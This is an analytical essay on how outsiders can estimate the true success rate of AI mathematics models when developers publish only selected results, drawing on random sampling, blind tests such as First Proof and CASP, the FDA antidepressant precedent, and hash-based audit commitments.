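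Most of this information would fit in a spreadsheet with one row per problem, listing the number of runs, the cost and the outcome. The random sample takes more work because somebody has to examine each output.

### Why 59 outputs are enough

A sample can be small and still give a useful limit on the error rate. Suppose a share e of a large collection of outputs is wrong, and an outsider picks n of them at random. The probability that the sample contains no errors is

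(1 − e)^n.

If 5% or more of the outputs were wrong, a random sample of 59 would have at most about a 4.9% chance of containing no errors. An outsider who checks such a sample and finds no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. A sample of 58 is slightly too small, because that chance rises to 5.1%.

A random sample of 59 outputs gives about the same assurance for a collection of 700 manuscripts as for one of 700,000. The sample has to be larger if the limit is stricter or if some errors turn up in it.

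| Errors found | Sample needed for an error rate below 5% | Sample needed for an error rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The outsider has to choose a row of the table in advance, because someone who checks 59 outputs, finds one error and then extends the sample to 93 gives the model two chances to pass. If the true error rate is 5%, someone following this procedure will wrongly conclude that it is lower about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

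The arithmetic also assumes that the outsider recognises every error. If referees catch only 80% of errors, a clean sample of 59 supports a limit of about 6.2%. Refereeing 59 research papers is demanding but feasible. It would take about 45 people, with as many referees per paper as in the second round of First Proof.

A sample of published outputs measures only how reliable the publications are. To estimate the hit rate, an outsider has to sample the withheld outputs too. In the earlier example, the developer has 1,000 outputs and publishes 50 correct ones, so its hit rate could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. If an outsider examines 59 of the 950 withheld outputs at random and none is correct, then at most about 5% of the withheld outputs are correct, and the hit rate is between 5% and 9.7%. If 20 of the 59 are correct, the hit rate is probably between 26% and 50%. In either case, a few weeks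 of refereeing would remove most of the uncertainty.

### Who draws the sample

An outsider has to draw the sample because a developer can look at the outputs before choosing. If 100 of 722 manuscripts contain errors and the developer knows which, it can hand over 59 of the correct ones and call them a random sample. Nothing in those 59 manuscripts would show that they had been handpicked.

A researcher can bias a sample without intending to deceive. After drawing one at random, they may notice a corrupted file or an unusual problem in it and draw again. If 5% of the outputs are wrong, a random sample of 59 contains no errors about once in 20 draws, so someone who draws 14 samples has an even chance of getting at least one without errors.

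The developer should number its outputs and finalize the list before the outsider picks the random numbers. A developer that knew the numbers first could put its best proofs in those positions or repair the proofs already there.

A developer might refuse to show some of the chosen outputs because they are dangerous or commercially sensitive. The cautious response is to count every refusal as an error. If the developer refuses 5 of the 59 and the other 54 are correct, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate rises from 5% to about 17%. If the developer could substitute other outputs, it could remove the ones the outsider most needs to see.

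Even a well-drawn sample represents only the list it came from. If the developer left a thousand failures off that list, the sample cannot include them, so outsiders need separate proof that the list is complete.

### How OpenAI produced the October results

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 included some of the seven items, so it is a good case for judging how much partial disclosure achieves. The results came from testing the model. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI expanded its mathematical evaluations after scores on its existing benchmarks reached their ceiling. According to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, which relays New York Times reporting, the company built new test sets from unsolved problems in some of the hardest areas of research.

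*OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (Chip.pl, 2026) reports that employees picked the results they considered especially significant from the model's answers to roughly 4,000 problems. These became the 722 manuscripts in 372 families. OpenAI says most results followed one fixed procedure and took, on average, as much computing as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, which anyone can buy. It named exceptions, including a result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, whose write-up people had also edited for readability.

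Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives 9.3%, but this is not the model's hit rate, because families do not match problems one to one and some contain only partial progress. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, describe the output as a claim to have solved 372 of the 4,000 problems. By their count, OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%.

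The correctness of many results is also uncertain. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, but four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives a lower count of 127 solved problems with formal code. The share of the 4,000 that succeeded therefore depends on what counts as a success.

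| What counts as a success | Number | Share of about 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any family of results | 372 | 9.3% |
| A claimed full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A main result with a Lean proof, at 42% | about 156 | 3.9% |
| A solved problem with formal code, by Hindustan Times' count | 127 | 3.2% |

All four figures also leave out any correct solutions that OpenAI withheld as too minor, and there could be many. Leech and colleagues compare the October figure with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement and regard the new rate as lower. But if the model had solved 45% of the 4,000 problems, it would have produced 1,800 solutions, and OpenAI could have reached 372 families by publishing roughly one in five. The fall from 45% to 9.3% could reflect harder problems, a stricter choice of what to publish, or both.

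Infobae reports that, according to OpenAI, the model failed on thousands of problems. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the success rate per problem would be no more than about 50%, which would be the first upper limit on the October rate. The report is weak evidence for that limit, though, because somebody may have subtracted 372 from 4,000 and so counted unpublished successes as failures.

It is also unclear where all the problems came from. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model poses problems itself, and OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this, Infobae reports. If 100 of the 372 families answered questions the model came up with along the way, only the other 272 should be divided by the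 4,000 posed problems, and the hit rate would fall from 9.3% to 6.8%. If a model instead wrote the 4,000 problems, the rate might be a poor guide to how well OpenAI's model would do on questions from mathematicians.

### One prompt and one agent

A developer would also have to disclose the number of attempts and the amount of human help. OpenAI's claim that nearly every result came from a single prompt to a single agent concerns both. Scientific American, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), called this a striking difference from the Navier–Stokes solution in September, which took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars in computing power.

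Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing costs between $100 and $1,000 per result, which they say rules out swarms of that size. If OpenAI's average is accurate, they are right about the typical result, though not about the exceptions. But the average, like the $2,000 figure in August, covers only the results OpenAI selected, so it leaves out the problems the model failed to solve. Engadget reports that the company also did not publish computing times for individual problems.

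The claim also does not state how many times OpenAI ran each prompt. A proof can come from one prompt and one agent and still be the only success in 50 runs. The success rate on that problem would then be 2% per attempt, even though the description of the successful run was accurate.

Sutherland's advice to treat the claim as unverified until others can replicate the results is therefore reasonable, even for theorems with a flawless Lean proof. An outsider with the model and the prompt could run the same problem ten times and count the successes, but neither is fully available. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten results, and Engadget and International Business Times reported that OpenAI had not published the prompts.

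thezvi quotes one line of a prompt, an instruction to the model to resolve a problem and present a full solution even if the problem is "open". This encourages the model but gives it no mathematical help. If OpenAI released all the prompts, outsiders could judge in minutes whether the others also lacked such help.

### What the advisory group asked for

A week before the release, a group of mathematicians published recommendations that covered much of this missing information. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, and with its agreement they formed an independent group instead. AGMAI says its members accept no payment for the work and have no power over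 any company's decisions.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (29 September 2026) drew on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. It first asks AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that the wider scientific community cannot use. The rest advises companies that do so anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it, the usual customs of preprints, refereeing and talks should apply. AGMAI sets out five technical norms for results that nobody yet understands, and asks the companies to pay for the work of understanding those results.

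Two of the five recommendations directly concern the hit rate. For each result, the company should publish the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of the chain of thought (the model's written reasoning), the time taken and the estimated cost. For a large batch of results, it should also publish a document explaining how it chose the problems and how many others "of comparable difficulty the models tried and failed to solve".

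OpenAI followed some of the recommendations in October.

| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on closed models | Continued |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, with a version history and citation details |
| Name the model | Did not name it |
| Publish the prompts for each result | Published them for ten results at most |
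| Summarise the reasoning for each result | Did so for ten |
| Give the time and cost for each result | Gave an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Formalized about 42% of the main results |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave only the approximate total posed |

OpenAI says it consulted the group and has "drawn on their advice and public recommendations", according to a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). It describes the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledges that some unformalized results could contain errors. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the company will add more formalizations as they become available and is exploring repositories hosted by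 the mathematical community. OpenAI also promised to pay for workshops and conferences. For future releases, Engadget quotes it as committing to better citations, exposition and presentation, which would make the successes easier to read without revealing any failures.

According to TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?*, the Association for Human Mathematics objected that OpenAI claimed legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring the group's opening request. If OpenAI had followed that request and tested only models that outsiders can use, outsiders could have measured the hit rate themselves, and much of the other disclosure would have been less urgent.

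Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, and told Scientific American that this is how open science works. His demand goes further than AGMAI's, which the company could meet with a number while deciding for itself which failures were "comparable". Suppose a model solves 800 of 4,000 problems. If the company judges 2,000 of the 3,200 failures to be much harder than the rest, it can report 1,200 comparable failures, and the model's success rate appears to be 40% instead of 20%. With a full list, mathematicians could judge the difficulty for themselves and give the same problems to other models.

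OpenAI might want to keep the unsolved problems private so that it can use them to test later models. These problems have no known answers that could leak into a rival's training data, which would be a good reason to hide a test, but a rival could still solve them first. The company could reduce that risk for a while by publishing the outcomes first and the problems later. It probably has the outcomes already, since an evaluation is meant to produce a score.

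AGMAI's technical norms do not include the error rates of the internal filter or a random sample of withheld outputs. This isn't surprising, since the group was mainly concerned with helping people understand the results. But an outsider with everything AGMAI requested would still have to trust the company's judgment of which unpublished answers were wrong.

On 26 October OpenAI released the model's output for two further results, on the Kakeya conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but kept its proof about Yang–Mills theory private. Three days later, at a meeting at the Royal Society in London, many mathematicians criticized how AI companies had handled their models' results. Hindustan Times reported that mathematicians did not feel the companies were keeping their promises to be more transparent.

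### How a regulator came to hold the denominator

Medicine has had the same problem for decades, but outsiders eventually saw the full set of trials for antidepressants, including the unpublished ones. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and four colleagues compared the published trials with those in the agency's files. Their paper, *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), covers 74 trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients.

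| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 trials (51%) were positive. The drugs' average effect was also 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

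The gap arose because companies and researchers left 23 trials unpublished and presented another 11 as successes when the FDA had not judged them successful. Disclosing the number of missing trials would have corrected only the first problem. If the doctor had known that there were 74 trials in total, he or she could have calculated that the share with positive results was between 65% (48 of 74), if all 23 unpublished trials had failed, and 96%, if all had succeeded. The true figure of 51% is below this range because both bounds rely on the published results being accurate.

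Mathematics has an advantage over medicine here, because checking proofs in Lean makes it very hard to pass off a failed one as a theorem. But a developer can still describe its results generously by counting a special case as progress on a famous problem, and a reader who sees only the totals may take it for a solution.

The FDA's record was so complete because companies needed the agency's permission to sell their drugs. They had to register the trials they intended to use to support an application with the FDA. Each trial's protocol specified in advance how the researchers would collect and analyse the data, so a company could not pick the most flattering measure after seeing the results. Companies also had to submit the raw data, which the agency's statisticians reanalysed. Turner's team obtained the older reviews through colleagues who had requested them under the Freedom of Information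 Act, and found the newer ones on the FDA's website.

The record covered only drugs that the FDA had approved, so it omitted trials of drugs that never reached the market. But for approved drugs, someone outside the company knew about each trial before anyone knew its result.

No outside body holds a similar record for a closed model. A developer doesn't need permission to publish a theorem, so no agency can demand the failures in return. The developer also files no protocol specifying the problems, the budget and the definition of success before the runs begin. Its attempts are much easier to hide than a clinical trial, which takes months and involves hospitals, ethics committees and hundreds of patients, any of whom might ask what became of it. A developer can run a model on a thousand problems overnight on its own computers, and the only record may be a log file that the developer can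 delete.

Leading medical journals also added pressure in 2005, when they began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered publicly before enrolling patients. Mathematics journals could adopt a similar rule for AI-generated proofs, but it would have little effect on a company that does not need to publish in journals. OpenAI, for example, posted its October manuscripts in its own repository, which required no journal editor's approval.

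## Measuring the rate on questions chosen by outsiders

No agency can require a developer to disclose its model's failures, but outsiders can fix the denominator of the hit rate by choosing the questions. They publish a list of problems with a deadline, ask the developer to answer all of them, and count each missing answer as a failure. The developer still runs the model in private, and outsiders see only the answers it submits.

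Suppose outsiders set 100 questions and the developer returns 40 answers, 30 of them correct. The success rate is 30% if missing answers count as failures, and the developer can't raise it by withholding doubtful answers. If the developer could skip questions without penalty, it could claim 75%.

The developer must not be able to look up the answers. Outsiders can choose problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published, so that every question is solvable and referees have a proof to compare with. Such solutions rarely stay secret for long, which is one reason to set a deadline. A short deadline also gives people less time to help the model. Outsiders can use open problems instead, but then they need a way to check answers without a known solution, such as verifying proofs in Lean.

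### First Proof's first round

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, set ten questions in fields ranging from algebraic topology to numerical linear algebra. Each question had come up in the research of one of the eleven authors, who had an unpublished proof of about five pages or less. They first published the answers in encrypted form, then released them in readable form about a week later, on 13 February.

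The organisers did not consider this a benchmark, because they had too few questions and no formal grading scheme. If a model solves five questions out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 19% to 81%. A longer list would be hard to assemble, since a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year, and nobody can reuse a question once its answer is public.

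OpenAI posted its internal model's attempts at all ten problems at the start of 14 February, Pacific time, within a day of the answers' release. The timing alone doesn't rule out copying, but about half of the attempts were correct, and a company that had copied the answers would probably have done better.

The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, named six of the company's proofs that he thought had a high chance of being correct. Within a week, by 20 February, OpenAI had read the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis and withdrawn its claim about problem 2, leaving at least five. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* later gave the same count of apparently correct proofs. Mathematicians could check the total themselves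 because they could examine the unsuccessful attempts as well as the successful ones, whereas for the August release they had to rely on OpenAI's count.

Five out of ten is the success rate per problem, but the number of attempts behind it is unknown. For some problems, people picked the best of a few attempts for OpenAI to present, so the success rate per attempt could be much lower. The figure also combines results from several versions of a model that was still in training. James Lee, a researcher at OpenAI, said the model solved two problems over the first weekend and at least three more as training continued.

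OpenAI's staff also helped the model. They sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked fruitful, and after hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They passed material back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style. The organisers had asked participants for complete transcripts but enforced no rules.

OpenAI's 20 February update added an appendix of prompts meant to simulate the human involvement. According to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, the researchers had not kept clear records of their transcripts and had tested the new technique on only one of the proofs. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the model would have solved five problems unaided.

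The test also gives some idea of how accurate claims are. Five of the six proofs that Pachocki named seem to have been correct, but he named them after experts had given feedback, so this measures the judgment of the company and its advisers as well as the model's performance. Public models did much worse without that help. The Sociable reports that in the organisers' own trials, these models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct.

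Google DeepMind also submitted answers to every question, using Aletheia, the agent from the study of 700 Erdős problems. Scientific American reports that it seemed to solve six, although experts disagreed about one of them. Together, the two companies solved up to eight problems, at least partially. Outside groups using public models solved only one problem beyond the two solved in the organisers' trials. The companies might have had better models, better software for coordinating them, or undisclosed help from mathematicians, but a test without access to their systems cannot distinguish between these explanations.

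### A blind test for protein structures

Biologists have used this method since 1994. Every two years, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) tests how well researchers can predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Experimenters tell the organisers about proteins whose structures they have determined or will soon determine, but have not published. The organisers release the sequences, and research groups typically have about three weeks to submit predictions, while automated servers have three days. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures without knowing who made each prediction.

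In 2020 CASP tested DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which outsiders could not run until DeepMind released the code the following July. The model's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and CASP's organisers informally regard a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. DeepMind could not have reached that median by publishing only its best predictions, because the organisers chose the proteins. Groups also have little reason to skip hard proteins, since the main ranking adds up their scores across all the proteins.

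CASP also partly limits best-of-n selection. A group may submit up to five predictions for each protein, but it must label one as its first choice, and the main ranking usually relies on that one. The rule doesn't restrict how many predictions the group generates in private. Groups also estimate the error in each part of a predicted structure, so assessors can test calibration on proteins the groups did not choose.

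DeepMind entered the category that allows human intervention, and its staff intervened on some targets. The company later reported that an improved version performed equally well without these interventions. OpenAI made a similar claim after First Proof, but based it on only one proof. Once DeepMind had released its code, other scientists could test its claim by running AlphaFold without DeepMind's staff.

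CASP's check is fallible because experimental structures contain errors and some proteins change shape. The organisers also cancel targets when the experimental structure doesn't arrive in time. If the cancelled targets tend to be the hardest to predict, the remaining scores will look slightly too good.

### When outsiders run the systems

After the first round, First Proof's organisers decided to run the tests themselves. "If it is not a public model, then we need to run it," Mohammed Abouzaid told Scientific American. Otherwise, he said, it would not be clear what they were testing.

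For the next ten problems, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) accepted only systems that used publicly available models. The organisers ran each system on their own cloud account for up to 24 hours, with no human interaction, and published the logs and costs. These conditions almost ruled out human help, but they also excluded closed models. Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* noted that Aletheia and the full, unreleased version of Claude Mythos were absent. The organisers therefore obtained good measurements only of systems that outsiders could already measure.

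The four systems tested were GPT-5.5 Pro and three built by academic teams. Repeated timeouts from OpenAI's servers left one system without an answer to problem 6, so the double-blind referees graded 39 answers instead of 40. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning ones the referee would trust a specialist to make without checking them.

Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one of the four systems. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) reports separate results for two of the systems. The paper's own agent, also called ProofCouncil, passed on six of the nine problems analysed, and GPT-5.5 Pro passed on four. Problem 6 was left out because the agent timed out on it. The agent's rate is 67% if the missing answer is excluded and 60% if it counts as a failure. The 67% may be a better estimate of the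 agent's mathematical ability, but a mathematician using it that day would have got a passing answer on six of the ten problems.

Each system made one attempt per problem, but ProofCouncil's attempts cost about 27 times as much as GPT-5.5 Pro's. ProofCouncil, which has one model write a proof and another criticise it over many rounds, cost $3,186 for the whole set. GPT-5.5 Pro was queried once per problem and cost $117.

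The organisers' choice of problems may have lowered the scores. They first tried the candidate problems on several public models, partly to exclude any that a standard approach could solve, and those models solved none of the final ten. They ran these trials through a service that retained no data. In the first round, they had used OpenAI's and Google's own products with training on the conversations switched off, but OpenAI could still keep the conversations for 30 days.

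In October 2026 the organisers tested five systems on a third set of ten problems. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that each system had one attempt per problem. First Proof (2026) announced in a press release that ProofCouncil solved nine for $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none.

This third test also deducted points for wrong answers, to encourage systems to leave a question blank instead of submitting a bad proof. In the second test, GPT-5.5 Pro's prompt instructed it not to return until it had a complete proof, which gave it little reason to stop without one. The accuracy of a system's claims is more informative when it has a reason to leave questions blank.

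### Thirty problems from working mathematicians

Before the second First Proof test, Schmitt and colleagues asked mathematicians, mainly at ETH Zurich, for open problems they wanted an AI system to attempt. They ran ProofCouncil on 30 of these, at a recorded cost of about $213 per problem. They then sent the outputs to the mathematicians who had posed the problems, and 21 of them replied.

| Researchers' verdict | Problems |
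|---|---|
| Complete solution | 5 |
| Possibly complete, awaiting verification | 2 |
| Useful partial progress | 8 |
| No errors found, but little progress | 4 |
| Solved an easier problem by misreading the question | 2 |
| No reply | 9 |

The model completely solved five of the 21 reviewed problems, or 24%. But researchers might reply more readily when the output is useful to them, so the nine missing replies could bias this rate. If those nine outputs and the two unverified ones all fail, the success rate is 5 of 30, or 17%. If all eleven are correct, it is 16 of 30, or 53%. This range is still much narrower than for a typical closed model, because Schmitt and colleagues reported all 30 attempts.

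No reviewer found a false proof among the outputs presented as solutions to the stated problem. If the only outputs presented as full solutions were the five complete ones, the two awaiting verification and the two misreadings, then between five and seven of those nine claims were correct. The team used feedback from these runs to improve the agent, so the later version may have had a higher rate.

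A developer that published only the First Proof solutions approved by ProofCouncil's internal critic would have published a wrong proof and withheld a correct one. ProofCouncil's logs show that on problem 8 the critic accepted a proof that the referees rejected because it relied on a technical claim that the cited papers did not support. On problem 3 the critic rejected every version, although the referees accepted the final one with minor revisions.

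### Four counts from 68 conjectures

For the main run of *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with up to $300 and 72 hours to find a Lean proof or disproof. Bloom had chosen the open Erdős problems he thought most interesting and difficult. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, for a score of 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

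The rates are imprecise because there were so few successes. The 95% confidence interval for 2 of 68 runs from about 0.4% to 10%, and the interval for 0 of 68 reaches about 5%. Repeated attempts give better evidence that Astra's two successes were not luck, because it resolved both conjectures every time it tried, ten times in all.

These repeats were part of a less systematic series of runs, some with larger budgets or different agent settings. The table includes the original run and covers the 61 conjectures on which Astra completed more than one attempt.

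| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| Almost bipartite graphs | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Prime factors of sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Erdős–Sós conjecture on trees in graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Rational exponents for bipartite graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
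| 56 others | Unresolved | 0 of 172 | – |
| Total | | 14 of 192 | |

The same work supports several different hit rates.

| What is counted | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conjectures resolved in the benchmark run for at most $300 | 2 of 68 | 2.9% |
| Conjectures resolved in that run at the budget Astra really had | 3 of 68 | 4.4% |
| Conjectures resolved at least once in any attempt | 5 of 68 | 7.4% |
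| Successful attempts on conjectures tried more than once | 14 of 192 | 7.3% |

The first two rows differ because Adamczewski and Bloom priced Astra's tokens too low during the run, so attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost about $550. Astra also disproved the conjecture about subset sums in that run, but the researchers excluded this result from the benchmark score because it cost $405, which was over the intended budget.

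The last two rates are almost equal by coincidence. The 7.4% is a success rate per problem, with several attempts allowed, and the 7.3% is a success rate per attempt. The 7.3% also depends on how the researchers distributed their attempts. They tried the five resolved conjectures four times each on average, but the 56 unresolved ones about three times each. If each of the 61 conjectures had equal weight, the success rate per attempt would be 5.2%.

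Budgets also affect these rates. Of the 14 successful attempts, 2 cost less than $100, 6 less than $200 and 10 less than $300. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that at $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, a resolution would cost roughly $10,000 on average. They spent more than $220,000 on all attempts, or more than $44,000 for each of the five resolved conjectures. Some of that money went on resolving the same conjecture again, which improves the estimate of reliability without increasing the number of conjectures resolved.

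### Carrying a rate to other problems

A rate measured on one set of problems can be badly wrong for another. GPT-6 Astra solved 70% of First Proof's third set, but its pre-release version had resolved only 3% of Bloom's conjectures. With a budget of $200 per problem, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 44% and 43% of a sample from *OEIS Open*, a collection of conjectures about integer sequences. Neither resolved any of Bloom's conjectures, even with $300 per problem.

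The problems were chosen in different ways. Those in First Proof come from working mathematicians who already have a short proof of each one. Most of the *OEIS Open* conjectures have probably received little attention, and a language model picked them partly because they seemed suited to automated proof. Bloom's problems had mostly resisted serious effort for decades. He chose them in August 2026, after AI systems had settled some famous Erdős problems, including the unit distance conjecture. A similar list drawn up in April could have included that conjecture, and the newest models might have scored higher on such a list.

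Extrapolation is much safer when the test problems are a random sample of the problems of interest. Adamczewski tested the newest models on a random 100 of the 492 conjectures in *OEIS Open*. He estimates from the 44% score that the best current models would resolve about 216 of the full set at $200 each. The 95% range from sampling error is roughly 175 to 260. Testing more conjectures about integer sequences would not have let him estimate the score on Erdős problems in this way.

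The budget has to match as well, because on *OEIS Open* the share of conjectures resolved rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. Using the same list for every system allows fair comparisons. At $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30%, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. Google DeepMind had reported 9% for an earlier, more elaborate system on the same 492 conjectures, at a similar cost per success.

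Nothing in OpenAI's August release supports the two assumptions needed to estimate its hidden denominator from an outside rate: that its problems were as hard for its model as Bloom's were for Astra, and that it spent about $300 on each problem. Under those assumptions, a rate of 2 in 68 would suggest that OpenAI tried about 340 problems to get its ten August results.

With more detail, an outsider could convert a model's success rate on an outside test into its rate on the developer's own problems. Suppose a model solves 80% of short lemmas and 5% of famous open problems. Its rate is 72.5% on a test with nine lemmas for every famous problem, but 12.5% if the developer works on nine famous problems for every lemma. An outsider could calculate the second figure from separate test scores for each kind of problem, but only with the developer's full list of problems and a similar budget. A developer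 can also screen for problems that suit its model, and the model may then do much better on the developer's list than on anyone else's.

### What a developer can still hide

Outsiders learn different rates depending on who runs the model and how often.

| Design | Success rate per attempt | Success rate per problem | Accuracy of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer answers outsiders' questions (First Proof's first round, CASP) | Unknown | Known, but for an unknown budget and amount of human help | Known only if the developer records which answers the model presents as correct |
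| Outsiders run each question once (First Proof's later tests, *OEIS Open*, the main *FrontierMath Erdős* run) | Known as an average over the questions | Known for one attempt | Known if the system can leave questions blank and people grade the rest |
| Outsiders repeat each question (the further Erdős attempts) | Known roughly for each question | Known for the number of attempts made | Same as for a single run |

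The Lean benchmarks provide little information about the accuracy of a model's claims. The agent keeps working until the checker accepts a proof or the budget runs out, so it never gets credit for a false one. Testing how far to trust the same model's unformalized proofs requires referees to check them.

A developer that runs the model itself can still use best-of-n selection and submit one answer per question. OpenAI's mistake about problem 2 shows that correct proofs are not always easy to recognise, but a week gives a company plenty of time to run a model thousands of times.

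A week may also be long enough for people to solve the problems themselves. OpenAI wrote that a university department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of the first ten in that time. Google DeepMind said its answers involved "absolutely no human intervention," but outsiders could not confirm this. A 24-hour limit would make human help harder, though a company could still put several mathematicians on each problem.

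A developer can also decline to enter. Scientific American noted that many AI companies were absent from First Proof's first round, and some may have tried the questions privately and been disappointed. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of ten questions, and its developer submits the answers only when at least seven are correct. The developer will enter about one round in six and average 7.4 correct answers in the rounds it enters. Outsiders can prevent this by making developers register before the questions appear and scoring any that then submit nothing as zero. First Proof asked interested teams to come forward by 14 April for the tests it ran at the end of May.

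Registration doesn't show how many samples the developer drew. Outsiders could limit the developer to one attempt per question, but to enforce this they would need a way to check the developer's private runs, such as assigning the random seeds in advance.

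## Verifying that no attempts were left out

A developer could settle many doubts about its hit rate by publishing a log of every attempt. Outsiders could check that each entry describes a real run and its true result, but it would be much harder for them to check that the log is complete.

In an earlier example, a developer with 100 successes in 1,000 runs dropped 800 failures and reported a success rate of 50% instead of 10%. An auditor could examine all 200 remaining entries and find nothing wrong.

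### Fixing the log before the audit

A developer can use a commitment to keep its outputs private and still show later that it has not changed them. It puts each file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 256-bit code called a hash, and publishes the hash. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The developer can open the commitment later by releasing the file, so that anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

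An outsider could guess the contents of a short file by hashing likely entries, such as the word "failed", and looking for a match. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random string, called a salt, to each file before hashing it, and reveals the salt only when it discloses the file.

A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one. The developer joins the hashes of its outputs in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. With 1,000 outputs this takes ten rounds. After publishing the root, the developer can open any one output by showing the file, its salt and ten other hashes, one from each round. An auditor can recompute the root from these without seeing the other 999 outputs.

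The auditor then opens outputs at random. If a share e of the committed outputs is faulty, for instance because the log lists a failed proof as correct, m random openings find at least one fault with probability

1 − (1 − e)^m.

An audit that opens 59 outputs at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty output if 5% are faulty, a 45% chance if 1% are, and only a 6% chance if 0.1% are. A random audit will therefore probably catch common faults but miss rare ones. Any output that the developer cannot or will not open has to count as faulty.

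The random choice must come after the commitment, and neither side should control it. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, use a public beacon, a network of computers that jointly publishes a new random number every three seconds. The developer registers its commitment with several independent servers, and a number the beacon publishes later picks the sample. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026) used a US government beacon to assign its experimental conditions almost two hours after sealing its analysis plan.

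A dishonest developer could still register several commitments to the same outputs, wait for the random numbers, and show only the audit that went well. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the effect for 1,000 outputs, ten of them bad, when the auditor opens 100. With one commitment, the developer gets a clean audit 35% of the time. If it secretly makes five, it gets at least one clean audit 88% of the time. The researchers propose agreeing on a name for the audit beforehand and having the servers accept only one commitment under it, which works if at least one of the required servers is honest.

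None of this shows that the committed list is complete. Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge that a sample of the committed items is evidence about the quality of those items but cannot show that nothing is missing. The developer that dropped 800 failures could commit to its shortened log, let a beacon choose the sample, and still pass the check.

Early commitments are still useful because they stop a developer from editing its log once it knows what outsiders will ask. A developer could publish one root every night with little effort and without revealing anything about its research. To hide a failure, it would then have to omit the run that day, before it knew whether anyone would ever inspect the log.

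### A public ledger of withheld findings

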